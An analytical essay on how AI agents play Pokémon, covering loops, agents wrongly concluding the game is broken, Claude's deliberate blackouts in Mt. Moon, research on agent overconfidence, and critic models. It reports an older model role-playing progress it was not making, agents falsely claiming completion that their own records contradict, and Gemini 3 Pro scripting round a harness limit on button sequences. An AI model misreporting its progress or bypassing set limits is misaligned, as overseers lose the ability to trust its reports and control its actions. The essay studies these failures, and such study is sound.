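Claude's 69-hour stay around Mt. Moon ended after the critic correctly told it that it was in a loop. Hershey's harness later had no critic, according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, so newer models had to notice their loops without one. At Erika's gym, Opus 4.5 escaped its loop by working on something else. By the time it returned, the harness had cleared its history many times, so the failed search was no longer in it, and the model was less focused on finding an open path. It may also have been lucky. Restarting Opus 4.5 outside the gym a few dozen times, with and without its notes from the failed search, would show how much the notes had held it back.

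A harness could force such breaks. Opus 4.5 took about 2,000 steps a day at the gym, so a rule that made it switch tasks after 500 steps would have sent it away after six hours instead of four days. But a rule based only on time would also interrupt useful repetition. After losing to Misty, Gemini spent more than 24 hours fighting wild Pokémon to train a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, then won the rematch. It repeated the same actions for most of that day, and only its Pokémon's rising levels showed that it wasn't stuck.

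## Concluding that the game is broken, and fainting on purpose

After failing at the same thing for hours, an agent may doubt the game instead of its plan, as Claude did as early as the first months of Hershey's project. According to Dexerto's *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?*, Claude got stuck in a corner in June 2024 and eventually wrote a letter formally requesting a reset. Dexerto gives no source for the story and doesn't print the letter.

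Hershey seems to have seen this more than once. According to Summify's *Claude Plays Pokémon Hackathon*, a machine-written summary of a talk he gave to programmers, older versions of Claude often declared the game "bugged" and asked for a reset when they were stuck, and newer ones have largely stopped. The summary also describes an older model that would sometimes role-play progress it wasn't making. The summary is unreliable for exact wording, but its account is consistent with the letter.

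On its first full public run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't work out that it had to visit Bill. Viewers reported that it kept walking in circles, entered the same buildings again and again, and complained that the game might be broken. Engadget, which interviewed Hershey, confirms that the failure to talk to Bill ended the run, but only viewers report the complaint. Someone running the stream said that some runs are simply cursed and polled the audience on whether to start over, and Claude eventually got a reset.

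In private tests, models showed a milder form of the same suspicion. The harness in *Research Notes* gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 a line of text with the character's location, and the models repeatedly argued that this line was "clearly in error". Without that line, they freely made up a location, and at least once a model decided it had jumped to a place four cities away. The arguments stopped only when the tester added a stern warning that the location came straight from the game's memory and that the model had to trust it absolutely. On the public stream, Claude mistook Cerulean's gym for the burgled house and insisted that the game's memory was wrong.

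The tester didn't count these cases or break them down by model, so they are weak evidence about Gemini and o3 in particular. Hu's small local model is a better-documented case of an agent wrongly concluding that the controls had failed. For more than 1,800 turns, it relied on its own note that no direction worked.

### Why repeated failure proves so little

Claude had some reason to suspect that the game was broken, because it kept failing, as it would in a broken game. But it would also keep failing if one of its own beliefs were wrong.

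Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent tries something that ought to work. The chance that a real fault blocks it is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the agent has misunderstood something is 1 in 5. Either way, every attempt will fail. Before the first attempt, a mistake is 0.2/0.001 = 200 times likelier than a fault. By Bayes' rule, each failure multiplies both figures by the chance of failing under that explanation, which is 1 in both cases. After n failures the ratio is

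(0.2 × 1ⁿ) / (0.001 × 1ⁿ) = 200.

A thousand failures leave it exactly where it started.

The remaining 79.9% covers cases where nothing is wrong except bad luck, such as a wild Pokémon interrupting at the wrong moment. If bad luck spoils half of all attempts, the probabilities develop like this:

| Failed attempts | The game has a fault | The agent is mistaken | Only bad luck so far |
|---|---|---|---|
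| 0 | 0.10% | 20.0% | 79.9% |
| 1 | 0.17% | 33.3% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.44% | 88.5% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.50% | 99.1% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.50% | 99.5% | practically 0% |

The first column may explain why the inference is tempting. A fault becomes more likely with each failure, and its probability rises almost fivefold over the first ten. But the probability can never exceed 1 in 201, because repeated failures rule out bad luck but not a mistake.

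Failing at something new can be evidence that the game is broken. Suppose a mistaken agent has a 30% chance of succeeding each time it tries a new idea, while a real fault would block every idea. Each failure then multiplies the odds of a mistake relative to a fault by 0.7, and after 15 failures a fault is slightly more likely than a mistake. Those failures justify more suspicion than any number of visits to the same buildings. In Cerulean, the agent could have tried leaving the city to the north and talking to whoever lived there.

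The calculation slightly understates the evidence an agent gets from failing to escape a maze, because even a confused player can find the exit by accident. If a mistaken agent has a 1% chance of getting out by accident on each attempt, about 530 failures make the two explanations equally likely. Claude's failures in Cerulean provided no such evidence, though, because it couldn't have got past that point by accident without meeting Bill.

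Claude Opus 4.6 had a better reason for doubt in Victory Road in 2026. It solved the first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. The later puzzles had many more squares to try, and according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, it began to suspect that there was no switch at all. A failed search is some evidence of that. If the agent has tried half of the possible squares without finding a switch, the odds that there is none have doubled, because an existing switch would have turned up half the time. After 90% of the squares, the odds have gone up tenfold. But the agent has to remember which squares it has tried, and it should start out nearly certain that there is a switch, having just used one in the same cave.

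According to the retrospective, Opus 4.6 couldn't see the switch, but a viewer who followed the run says the model noticed that one square looked different and dismissed it as an item or floor decoration. Pushing the boulder onto that square would also have been a quicker test, and it is the obvious thing to try before doubting that the puzzle has a solution.

### Faults that were real

Sometimes the setup really does cause the problem. For example, the harness's delay between button presses trapped Gemini on the Cycling Road. *Gemini 2.5* reports that this can happen on two squares of the road. Gemini would have had no way out if it hadn't already taught FLY to one of its Pokémon.

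Google's team doesn't mention whether Gemini suspected a fault. By the time walking, DIG and ESCAPE ROPE had all failed, some suspicion would have been reasonable, since those were different tests. But a correct diagnosis wouldn't have freed it, because it had no control over the delay. What freed it was one more item on a short list of ways to leave a place. Trying each of the four once should take minutes, and Gemini needed four hours, so the team's praise for its reasoning is fair only if we don't look at the clock. (FLY isn't something players normally use as an escape, which may be why it came last.)

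One gang member in the Rocket Hideout gives up his key only when the player speaks to him twice. This was a fault in the game itself, which the developers fixed in the later Pokémon Yellow. An agent that never repeated a failed action would get stuck there, and so would one that correctly concluded the game was broken. Repeating an action once takes little time, but the agents' problem was that they went on to repeat failed actions a few hundred more times.

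These two cases also give a rough check on the figure of 1 in 1,000. Gemini's two runs lasted more than 1,200 hours. If we guess that it got properly stuck 200 times, two real faults would put the chance of a fault at 1 in 100, and a mistake would still be 20 times more likely than a fault.

Many ordinary obstacles also look like faults in the game. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* notes that Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item it needed. In Silph Co., Claude Opus 4.7 had the Card Key that opens the doors, but it mistook a door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out how to use the key. It gave up, did something else for a while, and found the answer when it came back.

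*Gemini Plays Pokemon* says it might take weeks before Zhang would consider Gemini truly stuck. Viewers of the Claude stream were less patient. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* recounts that during Opus 4.5's long run, they routinely declared it doomed and called for the developer to step in, and then Claude would stumble into the solution. The viewers took repeated failure as proof that success was impossible, much as Claude had in Cerulean.

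### Children who blame the game

One commenter on the stream argued that none of this is peculiar to language models. A six-year-old playing Pokémon on Twitch would probably also get stuck on trivial obstacles, forget what they were doing, and complain that the game must be broken. Another viewer thought Claude sounded like a teenager who blames a slow connection when he loses a gunfight.

Games seem intuitive to people because their makers watch players get stuck and then change the game. Pokémon's makers couldn't do this with language models in the 1990s. Even adults who never play video games often can't finish a game's tutorial. So getting stuck where an experienced player wouldn't, and then concluding that the game is broken, is weak evidence of a deep defect in a model.

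But after complaining, children usually keep trying things. A commenter who played games as a child without understanding English described how a child uses a healing potion on a healthy Pokémon, sees nothing happen, and concludes that potions are useless. Claude writes the same kind of false belief in its notes. But the child goes on pressing things at random, and one day uses a potion on a hurt Pokémon and sees it work. The commenter was confident of having needed fewer actions than Claude, which seems likely, even allowing for nostalgia.

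Children can also get help. The commenter with the imaginary six-year-old joked about being able, at that age, to cry until a parent took pity. Others remembered looking up the answer or calling a telephone hotline. Claude, by design, had nobody to ask. Seen this way, the letter of 2024 was one of Claude's more childlike moments and also one of its more sensible ones, since Hershey was the one person who could do something. But a reset, which erases the whole game, was far too much to ask for when Claude only needed to get out of a corner.

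### The blackouts in Mt. Moon

In the run after the Bill failure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started over by blacking out on purpose. *The Blackout Strategy* has the fullest account. The first blackout was an accident, some way into Mt. Moon. For some reason, Claude concluded that it had woken up on the far side of the cave, and it added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achievements. From then on, whenever it found itself in the cave, it assumed that it had gone backwards and had to get out again.

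The map made this mistake harder to correct. Mt. Moon splits the road to Cerulean in two, and both parts are called Route 4. Claude was right that Route 4 leads to Cerulean, and it was on Route 4. The harness read that location correctly from the game's memory, but the name didn't show which side of the cave Claude was on.

So Claude searched the near stretch for a path that doesn't exist, bumped into walls, and wandered back into the cave. There it sometimes made progress toward the exit, but took this as a sign that it was going the wrong way. *The Blackout Strategy* quotes reasoning in which Claude notes that it is in Mt. Moon without a direct exit and continues, "my best option now would be to deliberately lose a battle". It then let its whole party faint, woke up at the Pokémon Center, and started looking for the path again. It did this at least eight times in a row, and it wrote a strategy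 file named after the trick, which it followed while neglecting all its other files.

Claude counted every one of these blackouts as a success because it woke up at a Pokémon Center, which it expected to be on the right side of the mountain. It would have woken up at a Pokémon Center whichever side the building was on, so even the eighth blackout was no evidence that it had reached the right side. Claude could have told which side it was on from the character's coordinates, which the harness sent at every step and which differ between the two ends of Route 4.

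The critic at first agreed that Claude had already crossed Mt. Moon, though its warning about the loop eventually got Claude to walk through the cave. A reader of the essay suggested a simpler check: describe the plan to a copy of Claude that hasn't seen the notes and ask whether it sounds sensible. That copy wouldn't have seen the record of clearing Mt. Moon. But Claude would probably have needed to tell it where the Pokémon Center was, and would have given the wrong location.

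Engadget reports a different order, in which Claude first fainted on purpose as a novel solution to the problem of leaving Mt. Moon, and only after waking up wrongly believed it had crossed the cave and deleted its notes on it. The order determines whether Claude had a clever idea and then got confused, or was confused from the start. *The Blackout Strategy* dates from the middle of the episode and quotes Claude's reasoning, in which Claude already treats the false route as verified, so its order is more believable for the repeated blackouts. Claude may still have deleted the notes after any one of them.

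Deleting the notes was the worst part. In a blackout, the player loses money and their place in the cave but keeps every item and everything the party has learned, and beaten opponents stay beaten. A player who remembers the cave can get back to the same spot fairly soon. Claude's knowledge of the cave was in its notes, so by deleting them it lost the one thing that would have made the second trip shorter.

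Each blackout also halves Claude's money, so eight with no income in between would leave 1/256 of the original amount. If Claude started with 3,000, it would have about 12 left, too little to buy a potion.

The essay's author found Claude's repeated sacrifice of its own team mostly funny, which is a better reading than the misalignment some viewers saw in it. Claude was trying to reach Cerulean throughout, and losing a battle would have been a quick way to get there if the Pokémon Center had been where Claude believed it was. Claude wasn't indifferent to its team in general, either. According to Summify's account of the talk, it protected its Pokémon more carefully when they had names. It still sacrificed this party, which included a Bulbasaur named Sprou, because it was wrong about where the Pokémon Center was.

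Gemini came up with the same strategy in a different harness. Google's team lists it among the strategies that context poisoning can lead to, and describes it as fainting on purpose "instead of attempting to leave". They don't say where or how often it happened, or include any of Gemini's reasoning.

### When fainting makes sense

Fainting on purpose can make sense when the walk from the last Pokémon Center is shorter than the walk from where the party is now. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cave takes 400 steps to cross with good notes, and that the party is 300 steps in. If the agent knows the last 100 steps and the party can survive them, a blackout quadruples the remaining distance. If the agent is lost and would wander for 1,000 steps before finding the exit, starting again from the Center with good notes saves 600 steps and restores the party's health.

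Without the notes, an agent that blacked out would just wander from the entrance instead of from the middle of the cave. If an agent believes, as Claude did, that the Pokémon Center is on the far side, it will expect only a short walk from there, so blacking out will seem worthwhile from anywhere in the cave.

Fainting costs the player half their money, which is a minor loss early in the game, when they have little, but a serious one just before they buy supplies for the final battles. DIG and ESCAPE ROPE avoid this loss, so fainting only makes sense for an agent that has neither or is somewhere they don't work.

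Easy exits have their own danger, because nothing discourages the agent from using them. By April 2025 Claude was in Mt. Moon again, now with a Diglett that knew DIG, and *Research Notes* reports that it had got stuck and dug its way back to the start more than 100 times. In a simple model of this, the cave has five stages and the agent gives up at each with the same probability. If that probability is 20%, the agent gets through on 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its trips, and needs about three trips on average. At 60%, it gets through on 0.4⁵, or 1%, and needs about 98. Each decision to leave may look reasonable, especially when the party is tired, even though the agent goes weeks without getting through the cave.

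Regular viewers came to see DIG as a curse on every version of Claude. In Victory Road it also resets the boulder puzzles, so an agent that digs out in confusion has to solve them all again. Opus 4.7, which finished the game in 2026, never learned the move. It picked up the item that teaches DIG when it already had a full party that couldn't use it, and later threw the item away to make room in its bag. One viewer considers this lucky, but another thinks DIG would only have wasted time because Opus 4.7's notes on the puzzles were so good.

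## Whether the agent can tell that it is failing

Claude kept sacrificing its party in Mt. Moon because it was wrong about where it was, and it took days to find out. To notice that it is failing, an agent playing Pokémon has to judge what is on the screen, what it has already tried, whether its plan is working, and whether it has reached its goal. The agents on the streams got all of these wrong at times, and one mistake often kept them from noticing another. For example, if Claude overlooks the way out of a room, it will write in its notes that it searched the room and found no exit.

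### What is on the screen

One spot in the Rocket Hideout held up Claude Opus 4.5 for about 9,000 steps. The only way forward was over two spinners (sliding arrow tiles) directly to Claude's left. But Claude had correctly placed its goal to the right, and it identified something there as the goal. It came to this spot dozens of times, and one viewer estimated that it noticed the spinners on fewer than five of those visits.

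Misreading the screen can't fully explain this. Claude also kept stepping onto green boxes as if they were spinners, mainly near its goal, though it had no apparent trouble telling the two apart elsewhere.

After hours of looking for the Hideout's elevator, Claude mistook a gray wall for it. The elevator doesn't look much like one, and *On getting unstuck* sympathetically suggests that Claude couldn't be expected to tell an elevator door from a pair of tables when it had never seen either. But Claude had correctly spotted this elevator earlier, and the elevator was in the direction of the wall.

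The viewer who described these cases thinks the model filters out whatever it expects to be irrelevant, much as people counting passes in a basketball video can miss someone in a gorilla suit. This is plausible and would be easy to test. A researcher could show Claude the same screenshot many times, sometimes asking it only to list what it sees and sometimes also telling it that the elevator is to the right. If Claude listed the spinners much less often in the second case, the goal would be causing it to miss them.

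Claude ignored the items on the ground in Silph Co., though it may have seen them clearly. One of them was its goal, but Claude was so sure otherwise that it considered picking one up a waste of time. The viewer who reported this also saw Claude spend days looking for an entrance 30 squares to the right without ever walking more than 20 squares that way.

Zhang roughly isolated the effect of vision by testing Gemini without images. The model played about as well as before, so Google's team concluded that most of its performance didn't depend on seeing the screen. Vision could still matter in Pokémon, because the harness was still describing the map in text.

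If Gemini hardly uses the images, misreading them didn't cause its search for the TEA or its trouble with mazes, so better vision alone wouldn't have fixed those problems. The evidence is thin, though, because Google's team gives no figures and the test covered only one stretch of the game.

Claude received much less of the map as text, so vision probably mattered more on its stream. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* suggests that poor vision was the main obstacle for both models. Vision is less of an obstacle now. Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5, which Hu quotes in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, reports that the model finished the game using vision alone, without maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game.

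### What it has already tried

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet went back to the barrier it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed" to have no passage, it may have ignored its own note. Its reasoning rarely showed any sign of the notes. People in the Twitch chat used to guess whether it would read its notes this time, and which part. It also seldom mentioned anything that had happened more than a few messages earlier, even when the record was still in its context.

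A note like this has to work almost every time. If the barrier comes into view 50 times a day and Claude takes the note into account 90% of the time, it will still search the barrier five times a day. If each search takes half an hour, it will lose two and a half hours a day.

Opus 4.5 was much better at telling when it was failing. It referred to recent events, avoided obstacles it had already dealt with, and often seemed to remember the last 15 minutes or so. When it saw in its context window that it was repeating itself, it usually tried something else. As a result, it quickly got through several areas that had held up earlier models for days or weeks.

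The agent could not notice repetition that went back further than its context, which covered about fifteen minutes, or roughly 20 to 40 steps on that run. An agent that remembers 40 steps can see five laps of an 8-step loop, which should be enough to make it suspicious. If a lap takes 60 steps, the agent never sees a whole lap, so each one looks like a first attempt. This may be why Opus 4.5 escaped from small loops but circled Erika's gym for four days.

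Notes could help the agent tell that it is failing if they kept a count of its attempts. An agent that writes "Searched the east side, found nothing" leaves the same note after one search as after thirty. Reading "searched the east side for the thirtieth time" should make it reconsider.

### Whether the plan is working

A commenter on *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* observed that the models don't seem to understand their own flaws, though nobody had prompted them to focus on this. Researchers have since asked agents directly, mostly by having them estimate their chance of success during a task.

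*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines what a good estimate would be. At step t, the agent's confidence cₜ should satisfy

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ),

where hₜ is the history so far and Y is 1 if the agent eventually solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. The definition uses eventual success because a long task usually has many good routes, so it is often unclear whether a single step is correct.

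For Pokémon, the definition would need a deadline. Opus 4.5 eventually got past the spinners, so it could have been 95% confident of success throughout those 9,000 steps and been right. It would be more useful to ask how likely it thinks it is to leave the floor within the next 500 steps. If the answer is 10%, it should look for another plan.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 499 software problems. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per problem, and after each call they estimated the probability that they would eventually succeed.

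All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they eventually solved and more slowly on those they failed. Early in a task, this difference made their estimates better at separating successes from failures, but later the estimates became worse at it than they had been after the first call. The models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

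A second experiment shows how such estimates affect decisions. The researchers offered each model nine coding jobs in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, and chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. The models saw the results of the jobs they accepted, yet all continued to predict success more than half the time. Their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those estimates. The Claude Sonnet models did learn to decline more jobs, which greatly increased their profits.

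This fits the streams well. Searching a wall for days is reasonable if the agent is nearly certain there is a door in it. Telling the agent to make better decisions won't help much if it remains just as certain about the door.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models, including Opus 4.5, on 100 harder software tasks. A second instance of the model, rather than the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success from the record of the work at three points along the way, and again from the finished code.

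| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate at 25% of the work | At 50% | At 75% | From the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The agent's confidence estimates fell about as much when it was succeeding as when it was failing, so the drop is not evidence that it recognized failure. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve, by 46 points compared with 38 on the tasks it failed. A harness that stopped Claude whenever its confidence fell would therefore have interrupted good attempts at least as often as bad ones.

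Claude became more confident during the work in one study and less confident in the other. The studies used different tasks and models, but they also differed in whether they asked the model doing the task or a second instance reading about it. A model in the middle of a task may be more committed to its plan than a second instance would be. Asking both about the same attempts would show whether this difference affects confidence.

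Confidence does become informative at the very end, at least in research tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models with public weights answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. The researchers measured how well confidence separated success from failure using AUROC, the chance that a model was more confident in a randomly chosen successful attempt than in a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

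Halfway through an attempt, the score was 0.60 at best, and it was still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps. It jumped to 0.85 at the last step. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, the agents abandoned their line of search 8.5 times per attempt on average, so their early confidence was mostly about ideas they later dropped. In the five steps before the last change of direction, confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

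This explanation doesn't fit Claude's loops, in which it changed direction too rarely. The researchers advise letting the agent finish, then restarting if its final confidence is low. That is impractical for a full game of Pokémon, which can take months. It could work for a single cave if the harness saved the game at the entrance, though the stream would then be a different test.

The case most like the streams comes from *ResearchGym* (2026), which had agents carry out AI research. One agent wrote that its results "should improve substantially" when they were near zero, and later that its system was "in strong state" when it scored about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. Each statement followed a change to the code or the start of a new job, with no new evidence that anything worked. When results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or too little training time.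 Claude did much the same in Cerulean City, where it moved to the next stretch of the southern wall after each failed search.

### Whether it has reached the goal

Claude sometimes declared a goal complete when it wasn't, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon*. It wrongly recorded that it had crossed Mt. Moon. Claude could easily check goals that earned a badge, because the harness listed its badges at every step, but crossing Mt. Moon didn't earn one.

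Outside checks like the badge list can make up for a lot of bad self-assessment. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks. A failing test or an error message would reveal the mistake, and a passing test would confirm the fix. This may partly explain why Claude was much better at battles than at exploring. It sees the effect of a bad move in battle almost immediately, but gets no error message when it looks for a door in a wall that has none.

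Without such a check, agents often report success after failing. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on errands in simulated personal apps, where a database shows whether they did what they were asked. Agents that announce when they are done claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The rate varied from 13% to 89% between models and was higher on easier tasks, where agents tended to stop after looking around very little.

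An agent can make such a claim despite having evidence against it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses "overclaiming" for reports that contradict the agent's own tool records, already in its context. Claude's claim to have crossed Mt. Moon was close to this, because the harness kept sending it coordinates from the wrong side. AI companies now measure the problem. For example, Anthropic's safety reports for its Claude 5 models include a score for false claims of completion.

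Agents can also fail to notice that they have succeeded. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), agents had to carry out tasks in a simulated environment and then report that they were finished. InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, usually continuing to move around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only 4 episodes, so not every model has this weakness.

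On its second run, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours solving Victory Road again after losing the final battles, although it could have used FLY to go straight back to them. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) describes an agent using Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer and smaller model, that passed several early milestones in Pokémon Red, then got stuck because it kept trying to choose its first Pokémon when it already had one. Its long-term memory had failed, but checking its party would have revealed the mistake.

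### Critics that share the player's mistakes

Both harnesses used a second instance of the same model to assess the agent, an obvious remedy if an agent judges itself badly. Claude's critic reviewed Claude's notes, but a comment on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes a broader role, in which the critic regularly analyzed Claude's actions and tried to keep it from getting stuck. Hershey may have expanded the role over time.

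Claude's critic has one clear success, ending the 69-hour stay around Mt. Moon. Gemini's critic wrote a review every 25 turns, so it must have written nearly 1,500 on the second run, which took about 36,800 actions. Nobody has published how many of those reviews ended a loop.

Google's team reports that Gemini's critic caused some of its fixations. The most likely source is the critic's walkthrough, which drew on the same mixed-up memories of other Pokémon games as the player's reasoning. If the player's reasoning suggested that the guard wanted TEA, the critic might well mention the TEA too, which would look like a second opinion. The critic could repeat a false tip four times before the next summary.

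Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the player is wrong about its situation 20% of the time, and that an independent critic catches 80% of these mistakes. Only 4% of the player's judgements would then be wrong and uncorrected. But if three quarters of the mistakes come from false lines in the context, and the critic relies on the same lines, it will miss all of those mistakes. Even if it catches 80% of the rest, 16% of the player's judgements will still be wrong after the review.

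Loops are easier to catch because the critic can detect them without accurate information about the state of the game. Even working from the false premise that Claude had crossed Mt. Moon, it could detect that repeated fainting had brought no progress. But it needs a long enough record. Gemini's critic would have had trouble recognizing a loop from the last 100 actions if each lap took longer than that.

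Giving the critic a fresh context helps only partly. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment saw only the task and the finished code, not the reasoning behind it, and were still far too optimistic. Seeing plausible code seems to have reassured them. On one task, an instance that hadn't seen a solution estimated a 45% chance of success because a crucial setting was hard to determine. The code failed, although a reviewer that had seen it estimated an 82% chance of success.

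Using a different model as the critic isn't an easy fix either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than other models' code, but Gemini preferred GPT's code to its own, and the reviewers were overconfident in every combination. Before any work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that models acting as judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done. A line such as "cleared Mt. Moon" in Claude's notes could mislead a critic in the same way.

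Changing the reviewers' instructions helped more. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs instead of asking whether the code was correct, the share of failed attempts that reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, a reviewer with the normal instructions gave a one-line fix an 85% chance. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

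Some of this improvement came simply from lower estimates for all code. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad code, so it got no better at telling them apart. Claude's and Gemini's fell more for bad code (Claude's fell 16 points for bad code and 8 for good), but with only 100 tasks this could be luck. The bug-hunting reviews also cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23.

Opus 4.7 finished the game without a critic. For a weaker model, a better critic might see the recent coordinates and screenshots but not the notes, and have to look for evidence that the player is wrong about its location. It would share the player's memories of other Pokémon games, so it might make the same mistake about the TEA. But on Route 4, it would have had a good chance of noticing that Claude was on the wrong side of the mountain.

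## Runs compared from 2025 to 2026: better models and better harnesses

Claude Opus 4.7 became Champion of Pokémon Red in May 2026, a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro first finished Blue. During that year, models from Google and OpenAI finished several Pokémon games, some longer than Red. The harnesses kept changing too, so the results alone can't show how much of the progress came from the models.

| Model | Game | Main help from the harness | Hours | Steps | Outcome |
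|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pre-release run | Red | On-screen navigator, notes | about 140 | 35,000 | Three badges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Map, pathfinder, boulder strategist, critic | 813 | 106,505 | Finished |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | The same, unchanged during the run | 406.5 | 36,801 | Finished |
| GPT-5 | Red | Map the model builds itself, goal list, notepad | – | 6,470 | Finished |
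| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Map of explored squares | 108 | 9,454 | Finished |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Game data as text, tools the model writes itself | about 408 | 24,178 | Finished, with all 16 badges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crystal | The same | about 408 | – | Four badges |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | On-screen navigator, notes | – | over 230,000 | Eight badges, stuck in Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | On-screen navigator, notes | – | about 30,000 to Victory Road | Stuck there for months |
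| Gemini, early 2026 | Blue | No ready-made map or pathfinder | – | – | Finished |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | On-screen navigator, notes, zoom, saved screenshots | – | – | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screenshots only | – | – | Finished |

A dash means no reliable figure is available. The GPT-5 count comes from Karten and colleagues' *The PokeAgent Challenge*. The Gemini results on Crystal come from a race Zhang ran between the two models, which Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* summarizes. The number of turns comes from Aigazine, which also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Crystal after about 42,108 turns. That conflicts with the model's four badges, so Aigazine probably misread a chart.

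### Why hours and steps don't compare

Gemini 2.5 Pro's second run on Blue took half as many hours as the first and about a third as many steps. Hours fell less than steps because each step took 40 seconds on average, up from 27. It's therefore unclear whether the second run was two or three times as efficient, even though the model family, game and developer were the same.

Step counts are even harder to compare between projects, because a step can be anything from one button press to a long walk. Suppose three agents each decide to move the character 20 squares to the right. One with a map-wide pathfinder might do this in one step. Claude's navigator only reaches the edge of the screen, about five squares away, so Claude would need four. An agent that presses one button at a time would need 20.

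A run's length in hours mostly depends on how fast the company's servers produce text, since the streams' harnesses freeze the game while the model thinks. According to *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, a programmers' discussion that quotes Zhang's write-up, Gemini 3 Pro was often overloaded and had long stretches of downtime that 2.5 Pro mostly avoided. Its 408 hours (17 days) on Crystal include that downtime and the delays from overload. Karten and colleagues say Gemini 3 Pro completed an unnamed game in 173 hours, which may be a different run or the Crystal run counted differently.

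*SpeedrunBench* (2026) tested four newer models on Pokémon Blue and measured their progress in frames, the individual pictures the game draws, which are the same unit for every player. Claude Opus 5 earned its first badge after 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6-sol after 283,474 and Grok 4.6 after 477,140. The human record is about 40,435. The Game Boy draws roughly 60 frames a second, so Opus 5 needed about 45 minutes of game time and the record holder about 11. Kimi K3 only got as far as collecting a Pokédex from Professor Oak. A test that recorded only whether a model earned the badge would have given Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok 4.6 the same score.

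Nobody has run all the main models through a complete game in one harness. The developers of the Claude, Gemini and GPT streams each get free tokens only for their own company's models, and paying for others is expensive. The tester in *Research Notes* didn't want to spend about $1,500 on the 50,000 steps that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might need for Mt. Moon. A commenter estimated that Gemini 3 Pro's Crystal run cost $22,560, pricing all 1.88 billion tokens as output. Input tokens are cheaper, so the real cost was probably well below that, but few people would pay for ten such runs to find out how much luck affects the results.

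### Two Gemini models in one harness

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller 2.5 Flash only as the pathfinder, and Flash did much worse. Zhang's Crystal race compared whole playthroughs by Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started the same game in the same harness.

Gemini 3 Pro finished the game, including a hidden last opponent, without losing a battle. Zhang projected that 2.5 Pro would have needed 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens to finish, about four times as many days and eight times as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro used. That projection extends from four badges to sixteen, so it depends on the later obstacles being about as hard as the early ones. Each model played only once, so both could have had unusual luck, but a gap of twelve badges would be surprising between two equally good players.

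Quantum Zeitgeist gives some reasons for the difference. Gemini 3 Pro calculated damage during battles and conserved its party's health, while 2.5 Pro planned badly and spent too long training. In the eighth gym, where the player has to drop boulders through holes, the text from the game's memory didn't show which ones had fallen. Gemini 3 Pro went in a loop until it looked at the screenshots instead. It also used the screen to read opponents' remaining health, which the text didn't include.

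The harness didn't allow the long button sequences needed to rename a Pokémon, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote a script to send them, using a feature that let it define its own tools. Quantum Zeitgeist praises this as engineering. The script was useful, but a developer might have objected to it if the limit was deliberate.

As in the second Blue run, Zhang told the models to disregard what they remembered of the game. Gemini 3 Pro struggled with a puzzle in which switches control shutters. When Zhang asked the same model about the puzzle in a separate chat, it usually gave the correct solution, so he concluded that the instruction had suppressed the memory. A skeptical commenter thought the model might be role-playing ignorance, but in either case it wasn't using the solution. It's also possible that the model knew the solution but didn't recognize the puzzle during the run. Another commenter proposed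 changing the switches in the game file so that the remembered solution would be wrong. That would be a better test than asking the model what it knows.

### Changes to Claude's harness

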